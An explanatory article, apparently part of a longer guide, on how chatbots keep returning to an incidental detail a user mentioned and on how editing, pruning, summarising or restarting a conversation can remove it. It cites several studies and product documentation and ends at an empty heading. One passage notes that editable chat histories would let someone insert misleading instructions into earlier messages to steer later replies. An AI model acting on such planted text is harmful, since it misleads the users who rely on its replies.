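Suppose a user's first message to a chatbot says that they plan to become a graphic designer, have a shellfish allergy and want a three-day trip to Lisbon for under €600. The chatbot suggests a hotel, some restaurants and a tile museum that "a future designer will love". The user asks for something to replace a boat trip, and the chatbot suggests a walk past old painted shop signs, without mentioning design. The user likes the walk and asks for directions from the hotel, which the chatbot gives. Finally, the user asks what to pack, and the chatbot lists a raincoat, a plug adapter and a sketchbook "for your design ideas".

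The user now wants help choosing a birthday present for their father, without another suggestion about design. Three of the eight messages mention the career plan: the user's opening message, the itinerary and the packing list. The plan probably also led to the walk past the shop signs, which appears in three more messages, one of them written by the user. A search for "design" would miss those three messages.

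The table compares five ways to edit this chat. The last three also remove the user's sentence about the career plan.

| Edit | What remains of the career plan | What useful work the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's sentence about the plan | The chatbot's two mentions, the museum, the sketchbook and the three messages about the walk | None |
| Delete the user's whole opening message | The same traces | The budget, the allergy and the original request |
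| Delete every explicit mention | The museum and the sketchbook, without the reasons for them, and the three messages about the walk | The reasons for the museum and the sketchbook |
| Rewrite every reply the plan affected | The user's own message about the walk | The walk, its directions and perhaps the museum |
| Regenerate everything after the remark | Nothing if the user writes new follow-up messages, but the walk returns if they resend the old ones | All four replies, including the hotel and restaurants |

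Deleting the whole opening message is worse than deleting one sentence, because it removes no more of the career plan and also removes the mention of the user's shellfish allergy. Regenerating the replies is the most thorough option, but chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the new itinerary may change in ways unrelated to design.

The user also loses more replies the longer they wait. They lose one if they regenerate right after the itinerary, and four if they wait until after the packing list.

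### Traces that don't name the detail

Whether the thorough options are worth the effort depends on how much the leftover traces matter. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which they mattered a lot. A user told Gemini 3.6 Flash that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user later deleted the messages about living in Paris and about the river, which included every message that named the city. The remaining replies still advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application stating their preferred city, Gemini chose Paris.

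This is a single demonstration, and the request called for a city. Ohrimenko doesn't report what Gemini would have written in a new chat. The clues were also unusually strong, since the Seine and the Louvre suggest Paris much more clearly than old shop signs suggest a career in design.

A detail can also survive when a chat interface drops the oldest messages. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model received only the latest five messages. The user's statement about living in Paris was no longer among them, but one of the model's replies still mentioned the location, and the model used it in its next reply.

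Ohrimenko therefore proposes a strict definition of deletion. To delete a message, the system must also delete every reply that the model wrote with that message in its context, then every reply that it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on:

affected(*m*) = *m*, plus affected(*r*) for every reply *r* written with *m* in its context

In an ordinary chat, the model receives the whole transcript each time it replies, so this means deleting every reply after the remark. All four replies about Lisbon would go, even if the directions to the walk were useful. The user's message about the walk would stay, even if the model's replies influenced it, because the rule covers only influence on the model's replies.

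#### Keeping track of what each reply used

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM to make strict deletion less wasteful. For each reply, it gives the model up to five earlier messages that are closest in meaning to the new request, and records which ones it used. A reply can stay if it didn't draw on the deleted message, either directly or through another reply.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. The user shared the facts, asked the chatbot to delete one, then asked questions about that fact and three others. When gpt-5-nano had the full conversation and was only told to remove the fact, it still answered 98.5% of the questions about it correctly. With DeLLM, it answered 2.5% correctly, and it still answered every question about the facts the user had kept.

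A simpler method deletes every message close enough in meaning to the unwanted fact. In a smaller test with gpt-4.1-nano, one setting reduced correct answers about the deleted fact to 9%, but also reduced correct answers about the other facts from 100% to 86%. To remove unwanted facts as thoroughly as DeLLM, the method had to delete so much that the model could answer only 25.8% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

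DeLLM can make answers less accurate even when the user deletes nothing, because it may leave out a message the model needs. In a test on 100 long conversations, gpt-5-nano answered 69% of questions about earlier remarks correctly with DeLLM and 76% with the full history. These tests also use direct questions about the fact, so they don't measure fixation. A model that can still work out someone's career plan won't necessarily mention it in a reply about a birthday present.

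### How much a partial deletion helps

Most users will miss some traces, so it matters whether removing part of a detail's history removes part of its effect. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A user argued for a wrong answer with increasing force, then asked the model to ignore the earlier claims and answer factually. The measure compares the wrong answer's probability after this conversation with its probability in a clean one:

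remaining effect = P(wrong answer after the reset) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

With the whole argument still in the transcript, the remaining effect averaged 46 percentage points. Removing the most forceful exchange lowered it to 41 points, and removing the medium-strength one as well lowered it to 28. It fell to almost zero only when Shnaidman removed all the exchanges in which the user had argued for the answer.

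These figures come from five combinations of model and test that Shnaidman chose because the effect was large. The models were also fairly small and old. A passing remark is much weaker than repeated insistence. Across all 14 combinations, the average remaining effect was 30 points after the user had pressed for a wrong answer, but 5 to 17 points when the conversation contained false information without that pressure. Partial deletion may therefore work better for a career plan than it did here, but the results give no reason to assume that deleting one sentence is enough.

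Deletion worked much better than instructions. Telling the model to ignore the claim, or withdrawing it, returned the model to its normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary did so in 11, and removing the argument entirely did so in all 14.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) comes closer to testing a single deletion. In it, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft took 111 passages from a model's own replies in 30 conversations. They removed one passage at a time, left everything else unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. But for 16 of the passages, accuracy rose or fell by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance alone.

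So most passages made little difference, and a few probably mattered a lot. If incidental details work the same way, a user could fix a conversation by deleting the right few sentences, but it may not be obvious which ones. However, the experiment removed the model's words rather than the user's, and it measured whether answers were correct. No published study seems to have deleted one passing remark from an otherwise unchanged chat and counted how often later replies still mentioned it.

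#### Editing the model's stored calculations

Some systems also save the keys and values that the model has computed for earlier text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) modified small Gemma 3 models so that they could exclude the stored keys and values for one exchange. In one example, the user wants the chatbot to forget that they now own four bikes but keep an earlier discussion of three bikes and a tourist office's contact details.

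Models with edited memories revealed fewer deleted answers than models that had only been told to forget. But the models had computed the keys and values for later messages while the deleted exchange was still present, so the exchange may have influenced them. An attack designed to detect this influence could still distinguish edited memories from memories that had never contained the exchange. Editing the text and having the model process it again avoids this problem, because the model then computes all the keys and values from the edited version. Any later message that repeats the detail still has to be removed.

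### Rewriting the history on request

Deleting traces of a detail by hand is tedious, and Barry and Hines built a chat interface that does it for the user. In its "Edit History" mode, the user asks in ordinary language for a change, such as removing a discussion of the economic effects of climate change. The system sends the request and the whole conversation to Gemini 2.5, which rewrites both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The new version replaces the old one on the screen and in the text the model receives for its next reply.

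Seventeen people tried three tasks with this interface and with an ordinary chat. In one task, they asked about Ireland's economic output in 2021, then changed the country to Iceland and the year to 2022. In another, they added constraints to an ongoing conversation. The third task, the most relevant to fixation, was to remove an outdated idea that was misdirecting the conversation.

Participants rated the rewritten conversations as cleaner and found it easier to make corrections and see which assumptions still applied. They were also less inclined to start a new chat. All these differences were statistically significant. Fifteen of the 17 participants said they would probably use such a feature, but the group was not typical of chatbot users, since 15 of them were technology professionals in research or software development.

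Barry and Hines also compared the ordinary and rewritten versions of one sample conversation for each task. On average, rewriting shortened the conversation from 8 messages to 4 and from 581 tokens to 238. The task of removing an outdated idea had the largest change, from 712 tokens to 66. In the ordinary version of that conversation, 92% of the tokens were in messages that a later correction had replaced.

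Participants said they were more confident that the chatbot would follow the updated constraints in a long conversation, but Barry and Hines didn't continue the conversations to check. They also didn't compare the accuracy of later replies or count how often a removed topic came back. The shorter transcripts are encouraging because they leave less old text to influence the model, but much of the reduction occurs because the system replaces the messages it corrects, while an ordinary chat adds a message for every correction.

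Rewriting also leaves difficult choices to the model. If the Lisbon traveller asked it to remove the career plan "and anything based on it", the request might or might not cover the walk past the shop signs. If the model removed the walk, it would also have to change the traveller's message about liking it, perhaps by inventing an activity the traveller had never seen.

### Automatic pruning

Other systems edit the conversation without being asked. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes one called AC3, which uses a separate model to review the chat before the next reply. This reviewer first reads only the user's messages and writes a description of what the user wants. It then compares the chatbot's replies with that description and lists what is right and wrong. If it finds a problem, the version called Reset replaces the conversation with the description,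 the work the reviewer judged correct and the user's latest message.

This design is meant to correct replies that misunderstood the task. It might not remove a user's career plan, because the reviewer reads the user's messages and could include the plan in the description. It might help more with the sketchbook and the shop signs, which came from the chatbot.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed correctly. In the database task, a simulated user revealed a question piece by piece. In the phone-support task, the model had to diagnose a customer's problem by running checks with software tools. That task used a more cautious version of Reset, with a limit on how often Reset could act.

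| Task and model | Full conversation | Without the model's replies | With AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions, gpt-5.4-mini | 56.1% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| Phone support, gpt-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Phone support, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Phone support, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

AC3 helped when the user's messages contained everything the model needed. In phone support, only the chatbot's side of the conversation contained the results of its checks. Deleting that side made the model repeat the checks until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this, but with all three models it still scored lower than keeping the full conversation. These gaps were too small to rule out chance.

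The researchers also compared replies that were generated for real chat messages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, chose AC3's reply over the one based on the full conversation about 84% of the time. On a separate set of 51 replies, GPT-5-mini chose AC3's Reset over simply leaving out the chatbot's replies, but three other models chose leaving them out. So it is unclear whether people would notice an improvement.

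#### Editors that repeat the problem

A model that edits a conversation can be misled by the text it is editing. When AC3's reviewer could see the chatbot's replies while describing what the user wanted, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics problems and from 53% to 11% on coding problems. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said didn't solve the problem. These tests used a version of AC3 that added its analysis to the conversation without replacing anything.

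Barry and Hines's interface may have this weakness too, because its rewriting model reads the whole conversation. But users tell the model what to change, which makes its task easier than finding a mistake unaided.

AC3's Reset was thorough but not selective. When the researchers planted a false statement in the chatbot's replies, Reset removed it 97.6% of the time, but it also kept only five of the 66 naturally occurring passages they checked. The improvement seems to come from rebuilding the request out of the user's messages, rather than from cutting only the harmful sentences.

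#### Condensing older messages

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces older exchanges with a shorter version. In the main set-up, a model condenses four exchanges at a time into one user message and one reply. Its instructions include worked examples of what to keep word for word, what to combine and what to leave out. A separate rule cancels condensing when the user has written a lot and the replies keep returning to the same information, because something important might then be lost.

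Across 13 models, the method generally kept or improved accuracy, and it shortened the history of ten-exchange conversations by up to 72%. Singh and colleagues also inserted one or two turns that were close to the topic but irrelevant to the task. These turns lowered scores by about 8% when the models received the full history. Condensing the history raised scores by up to 7 percentage points in these conversations, compared with about 4 points in the original ones. This is the most direct evidence that automatic pruning can reduce the harm from irrelevant remarks, although the study measured wrong answers rather than unwanted mentions.

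Condensing could also lose useful information. Accuracy on a test of recalling earlier content fell from 94.2% to 92.2%, and ratings for replies that expanded on a topic fell from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10. Without the rule that cancels risky condensing, the score for describing data tables halved. Ordinary summaries did worse than MT-OSC and often left out important user instructions.

The method may also act too late to prevent fixation. When it condenses every four exchanges, the model first receives a condensed history in the sixth exchange. The Lisbon chat has only four, so the model would still receive every mention of the career plan along with the request for a birthday present. The AC3 paper rebuilt MT-OSC and tested it on database questions, where it changed only 6 of 107 conversations. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 56.1% for the full history, a difference that could easily be due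 to chance. Condensing every two exchanges made the method act sooner, but accuracy fell to 47.7%.

### What an edited transcript can damage

Losing a constraint such as the shellfish allergy can be more serious than leaving a trace of the career plan. The risk is greatest when both details are in the same message, because the easiest option, deleting the whole message, removes both. Users can reduce the risk by replacing the message with a version that leaves out only the unwanted sentence.

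Deleting replies can also leave the user's follow-up messages referring to text that is no longer in the transcript, such as the walk in Lisbon. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* gives an example from a real programming chat. The user wrote that they were "still getting" the same error after following the chatbot's advice. With the earlier replies removed, the model suggested steps the user had already tried.

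Rewriting can avoid such gaps, but the model may change something by mistake in any sentence it rewrites. Some of Barry and Hines's participants worried that the new version had removed useful information, and wanted to compare it with the original. Barry and Hines suggest previews, an undo function and a version history. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user every message that a deletion would remove and why, then asking for confirmation. In the Lisbon chat, this would let the user keep the walk even though the career plan had inspired it.

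An edited transcript is also no longer a reliable record of the conversation. Someone who later read the Lisbon chat might see the chatbot recommend a tile museum for no apparent reason, or see the user praise a walk that no earlier message mentions. If the user asked why the chatbot had chosen the museum, it would have no record of the reason either. Barry and Hines warn that editable histories may be unsuitable where people need a permanent record, such as in legal work. They also point out that someone could insert misleading instructions into earlier messages to influence later replies.

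One solution is to keep the original transcript for people to read and send the model only the edited version. Ohrimenko notes that a system can mark messages as unavailable to the model without erasing them. That would suit a user who is tired of hearing about graphic design, but not one who wants the company to delete something private.

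## Which editing controls users and developers have

ChatGPT has no standard tool for the careful editing that the Lisbon chat needs. Users can usually rewrite one of their own messages, but the conversation then continues without anything that came after that message. Developers who build on a model can change any part of the transcript, because their software sends it to the model. But editing early text can make the next reply slower and more expensive, and it also makes some Claude models lose their earlier reasoning.

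### Deleting, editing and branching

Deleting a single message would remove it and keep the messages before and after it. Editing a message replaces it and produces a new reply from that point. Branching starts a new path from an earlier point, without the messages that followed it. The table shows how each change would affect the Lisbon chat at the point where the user wants help choosing a birthday present.

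| Change | What the model receives next | What remains of the career plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the opening message | The other seven messages and the birthday request | Two replies that mention it, and the walk it inspired |
| Edit the birthday request | All eight earlier messages and the new request | Everything |
| Edit the opening message | Only the new opening message | Nothing, if the new version leaves it out |
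| Branch after the itinerary | The opening message, the itinerary and whatever the user writes next | The user's remark and the first reply's mention |

Editing an early message therefore partly restarts the conversation. The user can copy the hotel, restaurants and directions into the new opening message, as long as they leave out the sketchbook and the walk past the shop signs.

In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, ChatGPT user wthrhonda211 reported that more than 300 later messages disappeared after they edited an early one. An OpenAI representative explained that the edit had started a new path and that the missing messages were on the old one. The user also noticed that ChatGPT still had memories that referred to the missing messages, so editing a chat doesn't necessarily clear what the product has stored elsewhere.

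Another user in the same discussion reported that the model's replies in the third version of their conversation seemed to respond to the second version, which the model should no longer have received. Nobody established why, but stored memories could have caused it, or the app may have displayed the wrong messages.

Branching removes the remark only if the user can branch from a point before it. ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" copies the history up to the selected message and leaves the original chat intact, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). If the career plan had first come up in the seventh message, the user could branch after the sixth, but in the Lisbon chat it came up in the first message, so there is no earlier reply to branch from.

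ChatGPT users can also regenerate a reply that mentioned a detail needlessly, though the user's original remark stays in the conversation. If the model keeps returning to a detail because it appears in the model's own earlier replies, the best time to regenerate is right after the first unwanted mention, before the model repeats it.

### What ChatGPT allowed during 2026

Reports about editing older messages in ChatGPT conflict, apparently because OpenAI changed the rules twice. *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a user complaint from spring 2026, says an update a few hours earlier had limited editing to the last message. *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* reports that a user could no longer edit their first message after sending a second, or regenerate earlier replies. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only*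 traces the limit to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

By mid-June, OpenAI had updated that help page for a newer model and the limit was gone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* said users could edit any of their messages, retry any reply and branch from an earlier one. So the complaints were probably accurate when users wrote them, but out of date a few months later.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the restriction widely, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for mid-February to the end of April don't mention it. Several forum users believed it was meant to make long conversations load faster, while AI Productivity guessed that the newer models had a technical limitation. During the restriction, at least one user still went back to earlier points by branching, but complained that this filled their chat list with copies.

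Once users could edit older messages again, many found that they couldn't return to the original version. ChatGPT had previously shown arrows beside an edited message for switching between versions. *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?* reports that in June one user could edit messages but no longer had the arrows. When j_dub reported the same problem in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI representative first replied that the arrows were missing only from the mobile app, and later that whether they appeared depended on the browser. After another user reported losing them in both Chrome and Edge, the representative wrote that older versions were "not consistently accessible".

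The problem continued in August. In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a user described copying part of a message into an email draft before editing it, in case they couldn't get it back. After 20 August, another user lost the arrows and a tool for jumping between prompts. OpenAI's release notes for 21 August describe a change that loads long conversations in sections instead of all at once. That could explain why the navigation tool came back for one user who scrolled to the top of the chat, but the notes don't connect the two.

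Missing arrows make editing riskier for the user but no less effective against fixation, since the model should receive only the current path. A cautious user can first branch from the latest reply, which copies the whole chat, and then edit the copy. Some users also found their old versions in their ChatGPT data export.

#### Deleting a single message

In *Delete individual messages*, Bharat_Chourasiya asked for a way to remove one message, or a sensitive part of one, without losing the rest of the chat. In a reply posted by late July 2026, an OpenAI representative wrote that ChatGPT had no standard option for either, and suggested copying the useful parts into a new chat and deleting the original.

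ChatGPT's ordinary delete button removes a whole chat. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from the user's history immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions.

In *Feature Request*, another user asked for a way to delete messages from the model's context in ChatGPT, instead of only hiding them on the screen. A hidden message can still influence replies if the product keeps sending it to the model. OpenAI announced no such feature in its release notes up to the end of October.

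By early December 2026, OpenAI had replaced the June help page with *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which has no instructions for editing messages. The new page is mainly about choosing a model and usage limits, so the omission is only weak evidence that the controls are gone. Users can check by looking for the edit button. In June, it was a pencil icon that appeared on the web when they moved the pointer over a message, and on a phone they had to press and hold the message.

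### Claude and Gemini

Claude seems to have had the most dependable editing controls of the three. Ars Technica reported in September 2025 that Claude users had been able to switch between branches with arrow buttons for more than a year. During the spring restriction on ChatGPT, several forum posters recommended Claude because it still let users edit older messages.

Gemini users seem to have had fewer options. Some of the same forum users said Gemini let them edit only their latest message. Artificial Ideas, a website that compared the three products in May 2026, found that editing a message in Gemini permanently replaced the original exchange, while Claude and ChatGPT kept it. Until weeks earlier, Gemini's edit button had copied the old message into the text box and left the original exchange in the chat.

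These reports are second-hand and several months old, so they are weak evidence of how either product works in December. If Gemini still has the limit, the user who mentioned a design career at the start of a long chat can't edit that message. They would have to either ask Gemini to drop the subject or start a new chat.

### Changing the chatbot's replies

Editing a message leaves all earlier replies unchanged. Some products also let users edit the chatbot's text, usually to finish a piece of work. ChatGPT users have been able to edit code blocks directly since February 2026, and OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists instructions for editing drafts in "writing blocks". Users can also highlight part of a reply and ask for a specific change, according to Nerds Chalk's *ChatGPT Now Allows You To Edit Its Answers Right Inside the Chat*.

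It matters for fixation whether the edited text replaces the original in the transcript the model receives, but none of these sources settles this. A user could test it by changing one unusual word in a draft and asking ChatGPT to quote the sentence. If ChatGPT quotes the old word, the model is probably still receiving the original.

Other chat products offer more control over the transcript. Dust announced in *Edit and Delete Messages & Conversations* (2026) that users of its workplace assistant could edit or delete their own messages. In the Lisbon chat, deleting the opening remark would still leave the itinerary's mention of "a future designer". Barry and Hines's experimental interface rewrites both sides of the conversation.

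### Automatic clearing for developers

Developers can delete a single sentence, such as one about a user's career plan, from the transcript before sending it to the model. This doesn't require a special feature, but their software has to find the sentence first. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears only thinking blocks and tool results, such as web search results or files that Claude has opened, so it can't remove a sentence from a user's message.

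The feature clears content by age, regardless of relevance. By default, it starts clearing tool results when the context passes 100,000 tokens, removing the oldest first and keeping the three most recent. It replaces each cleared result with a short placeholder. For thinking blocks, the developer chooses how many recent turns to keep. The default is one, so when the user sends a new message, Claude receives no thinking from its earlier replies.

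Clearing old thinking blocks might remove some hidden traces of a detail. If Claude had reasoned about the user's design career while planning the Lisbon itinerary, clearing them would remove that reasoning but leave the user's remark and Claude's visible replies.

Clearing tool results removes what the tool returned, but Claude still receives its original request to the tool unless the developer changes a setting. If Claude had searched for "Lisbon museums for graphic designers", the feature would clear the list of museums and leave the search terms.

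Developers can also combine the feature with a memory tool, which lets Claude save notes in files. Claude then receives a warning before the clearing starts so that it can save anything important. A detail cleared from the transcript could therefore come back later from a saved note.

### Why changing early text costs more

Prompt caching is the reuse of a model's saved calculations for earlier text, which makes long chats faster and cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The system compares the start of each new request with text it has recently processed, reuses the calculations for the part that matches exactly, and charges a lower rate for it. After the first difference, it has to process everything again:

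tokens to process again = length of the new transcript − length of the unchanged beginning

Suppose a transcript has 50,000 tokens and the user's one-sentence remark comes after the first 1,000. If a developer deletes the remark, the system has to reprocess the roughly 49,000 tokens after it. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, reading the transcript for the next reply costs nearly ten times as much as usual. Later replies can use the new cache, so the developer pays the extra cost only once.

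The system can't remove the sentence just by deleting the calculations it saved for it, because those saved for later text may also reflect the sentence. Ramesh's edited models had the same problem.

The cost of an edit depends partly on timing. The system discards its cache of saved calculations after a period without activity, so a developer who returns to an old conversation pays for full processing whether or not they edit it. Going back to an earlier point is also cheap while the cache lasts, because the shortened transcript matches text that the system has already processed. Claude Code's `/rewind` command does this, and Anthropic recommends it for abandoning a line of work entirely. As with branching, it removes a stray remark only if the user goes back to a point before the remark.

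### Details that survive a summary

When compaction replaces older messages with a summary, the summary may preserve the detail that caused the trouble. Anthropic provides developers with a default prompt for a version of compaction that runs in the developer's own software. The prompt instructs Claude to record the task, the current state of the work, important discoveries and next steps. It also has a section for context to preserve, including "user preferences or style requirements" and any promises Claude has made.

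A passing remark about a career plan could easily end up in that section. Claude's summary might then describe the Lisbon traveller as someone who prefers design-related activities, although they never asked for any.

The remark would also make up a larger share of the context. In Anthropic's example, compaction reduces a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. A ten-token remark would grow from about 0.01% of the context to about 0.4%, although its share doesn't directly measure its influence. The example also puts the summary in the assistant's turn, so the model would receive the user's remark as part of its own earlier writing.

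The instruction about promises could help or harm. If Claude had agreed to stop mentioning design, a good summary would record that, which would give Claude a reason to keep to it, but the record would have to mention design. The worst result would be a summary that kept the preference and left out the user's request to drop it.

Developers can write their own summary prompt. For instance, they could tell Claude to record personal details only when a request depended on them, but to always keep safety information such as allergies. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a prompt reduces fixation. Anthropic generally recommends another version of compaction, which runs on Anthropic's servers and may use different instructions. It also warns that the version with the default prompt is less suitable for tasks that need exact recall of early details.

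### Preserved thinking on Claude

Since August 2026, developers who edit earlier text on some Claude models have also risked invalidating the thinking blocks that follow it. Under rules that Anthropic calls preserved thinking, a thinking block from an earlier turn is valid only if everything before it is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages.

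In the Lisbon chat, removing the career plan from the opening message would invalidate the thinking blocks for all four replies. Changing the user's question about what to pack would invalidate only the block for the packing list, and adding a new message at the end would invalidate none of them.

By default, a request fails with an error if the developer's software sends an invalid reasoning block. The developer can instead have the system drop invalid blocks. Claude then replies without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the amount of text Claude generates, which developers pay for. It recommends this option only as a temporary measure while developers adapt their software.

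The rules depend on the model and on when the developer opened their account.

| Claude models | Accounts opened before 31 August 2026 | Accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Affected | Affected |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not affected | Affected |

Anthropic's guide for developers also lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking. Claude's own apps, including Claude Code, manage the thinking blocks for their users.

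The purpose is to prevent distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic accepts that developers also have legitimate reasons to change earlier text. Its tools for clearing old material and summarising conversations on its servers don't invalidate thinking blocks, but they aren't designed to find and remove a passing remark.

Losing the later thinking blocks may help someone trying to remove a detail, because a developer can't read those blocks to check for it. Anthropic advises removing every later thinking block along with personal data, and the same approach makes sense for an incidental detail. But it also removes useful reasoning, such as how Claude fitted the Lisbon trip into the budget, and Claude may have to work that out again.

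Switching models can hide a detail without removing it. Opus 5.5 can't read thinking blocks from Fable 5.1, so the system leaves them out when a developer moves a conversation from Fable to Opus. If the developer switches back to Fable, the blocks become readable again, so a detail that remained only in Fable's reasoning could disappear for a few replies and then return.

These are Anthropic's rules, and developers shouldn't assume that OpenAI's or Google's models treat earlier reasoning in the same way after an edit.

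## Whether starting a new chat solves the problem

When editing isn't possible, a user can open a new chat. The model then receives none of the earlier messages, replies or thinking blocks, so a remark that exists only in the old transcript can't affect what it writes. But the new chat also lacks the useful work from the old one. And it may not start empty, because many products add stored information about the user.

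### The case for restarting

The best-known evidence that starting a new chat can work better than continuing an old one comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, school mathematics and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user reveals how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour, how many Jay needs and how fast they melt.

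Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on 15 models, producing over 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages, and scores fell by an average of 39%. The scoring was fairly lenient in these longer conversations, because a model could try to answer after each message and, on tasks with a right answer, needed only one correct attempt.

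A lower average can mean that a model has become less able or only less consistent, so the researchers measured the two separately. For each instruction, they compared a model's scores across the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only six when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude is still 100 because its best runs are still right, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

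That is a reason to start a new conversation, which might go better. Making the model less random doesn't achieve the same thing. With the randomness setting at zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points.

A new chat may go wrong in the same way if the user spreads the information over several messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when Laban and colleagues split instructions into only two pieces. When all the pieces arrived in one message as a list, the 15 models averaged 95.1% of their scores with the unsplit instructions.

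The researchers also tested whether users could get the same benefit by repeating the information in the old chat. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
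| One new piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A final message that repeated every piece gave the models the same information as a single message in a new chat. But when that message followed the old conversation, GPT-4o-mini scored about 18 points lower and GPT-4o about 14 points lower. Repeating everything without restarting recovered only about half of what the models had lost. This comparison is the most direct evidence for starting a new chat, though it covers only two older models.

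### Newer models and a different explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They used four of the tasks and put the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average fell from over 90% to 48.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons before it replies, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Companies have released several generations of models since, so the drop may be smaller now. It probably hasn't disappeared, because the later gpt-5.4-mini still did much better on database questions with AC3's automatic pruning than with the full conversation.

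Liu and colleagues accept that the drop is real but explain it differently. In their view, the models don't become worse at the tasks. They misread what the user wants. A model trained to be helpful tends to guess the rest of an incomplete request and answer it, instead of asking for the missing details. The simulated user never corrects the guess and simply supplies the next piece, which the model may take as approval. The researchers write the probability of a reply as:

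P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is how well the model carries out a clear request, and Liu and colleagues treat it as stable. The second is how well the model works out what the request is, and they attribute the drop to it. They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because a model given an unclear request falls back on what an average user would want. As evidence, they point out that strong and weak models lost a similar share of their scores in Laban and colleagues' tests. All 15 models kept between 50% and 66% of what they had scored with the whole instruction.

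Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. It follows rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7% with a plain summary and 56.5% with Mem0, the system that retrieves stored facts.

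The mediator in effect restarts the chat automatically. The answering model works from the rewritten request instead of the conversation, so it no longer receives its own early guesses. The test therefore can't show whether these gains came from the clearer request or the clean context.

Laban and colleagues' final-message test separates the two better, because that message stated everything the user wanted. The models still scored well below their results in a new chat, so unclear requests can't explain the whole drop, at least in those two models. But the poor result for plain summaries supports Liu and colleagues' practical point that the wording a user carries over matters a great deal.

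### How far this applies to a passing remark

Neither study tested details that users mention in passing. The simulated users gave the models a task in pieces, and performance fell because the models guessed at the missing pieces. A wrong guess about melting snowballs leads to a wrong answer, but a reply about a birthday present can still be good even if it needlessly mentions a design career. The 39% drop therefore doesn't show how much starting a new chat would reduce fixation.

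One of Laban and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that some long chats don't need a restart. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document from German, two sentences per message, and neither model did clearly worse than when it got the whole document at once. The researchers think this is because the models could translate each part mostly on its own. The requests in the forum complaints were often independent in the same way. A chat like that may produce good answers and still keep bringing up an early detail, such as the user's cat.

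Two of their other findings are closer to fixation. Models relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers and gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Incidental details often come in the first message, as the Lisbon traveller's career plan did. However, the first message in these tests always stated the user's main goal, so its extra weight may have come from its content rather than its position.

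The stronger argument for restarting is that the user doesn't have to find every trace of the detail to get rid of it, as long as they don't include it in the new chat.

### Carrying the work into a new chat

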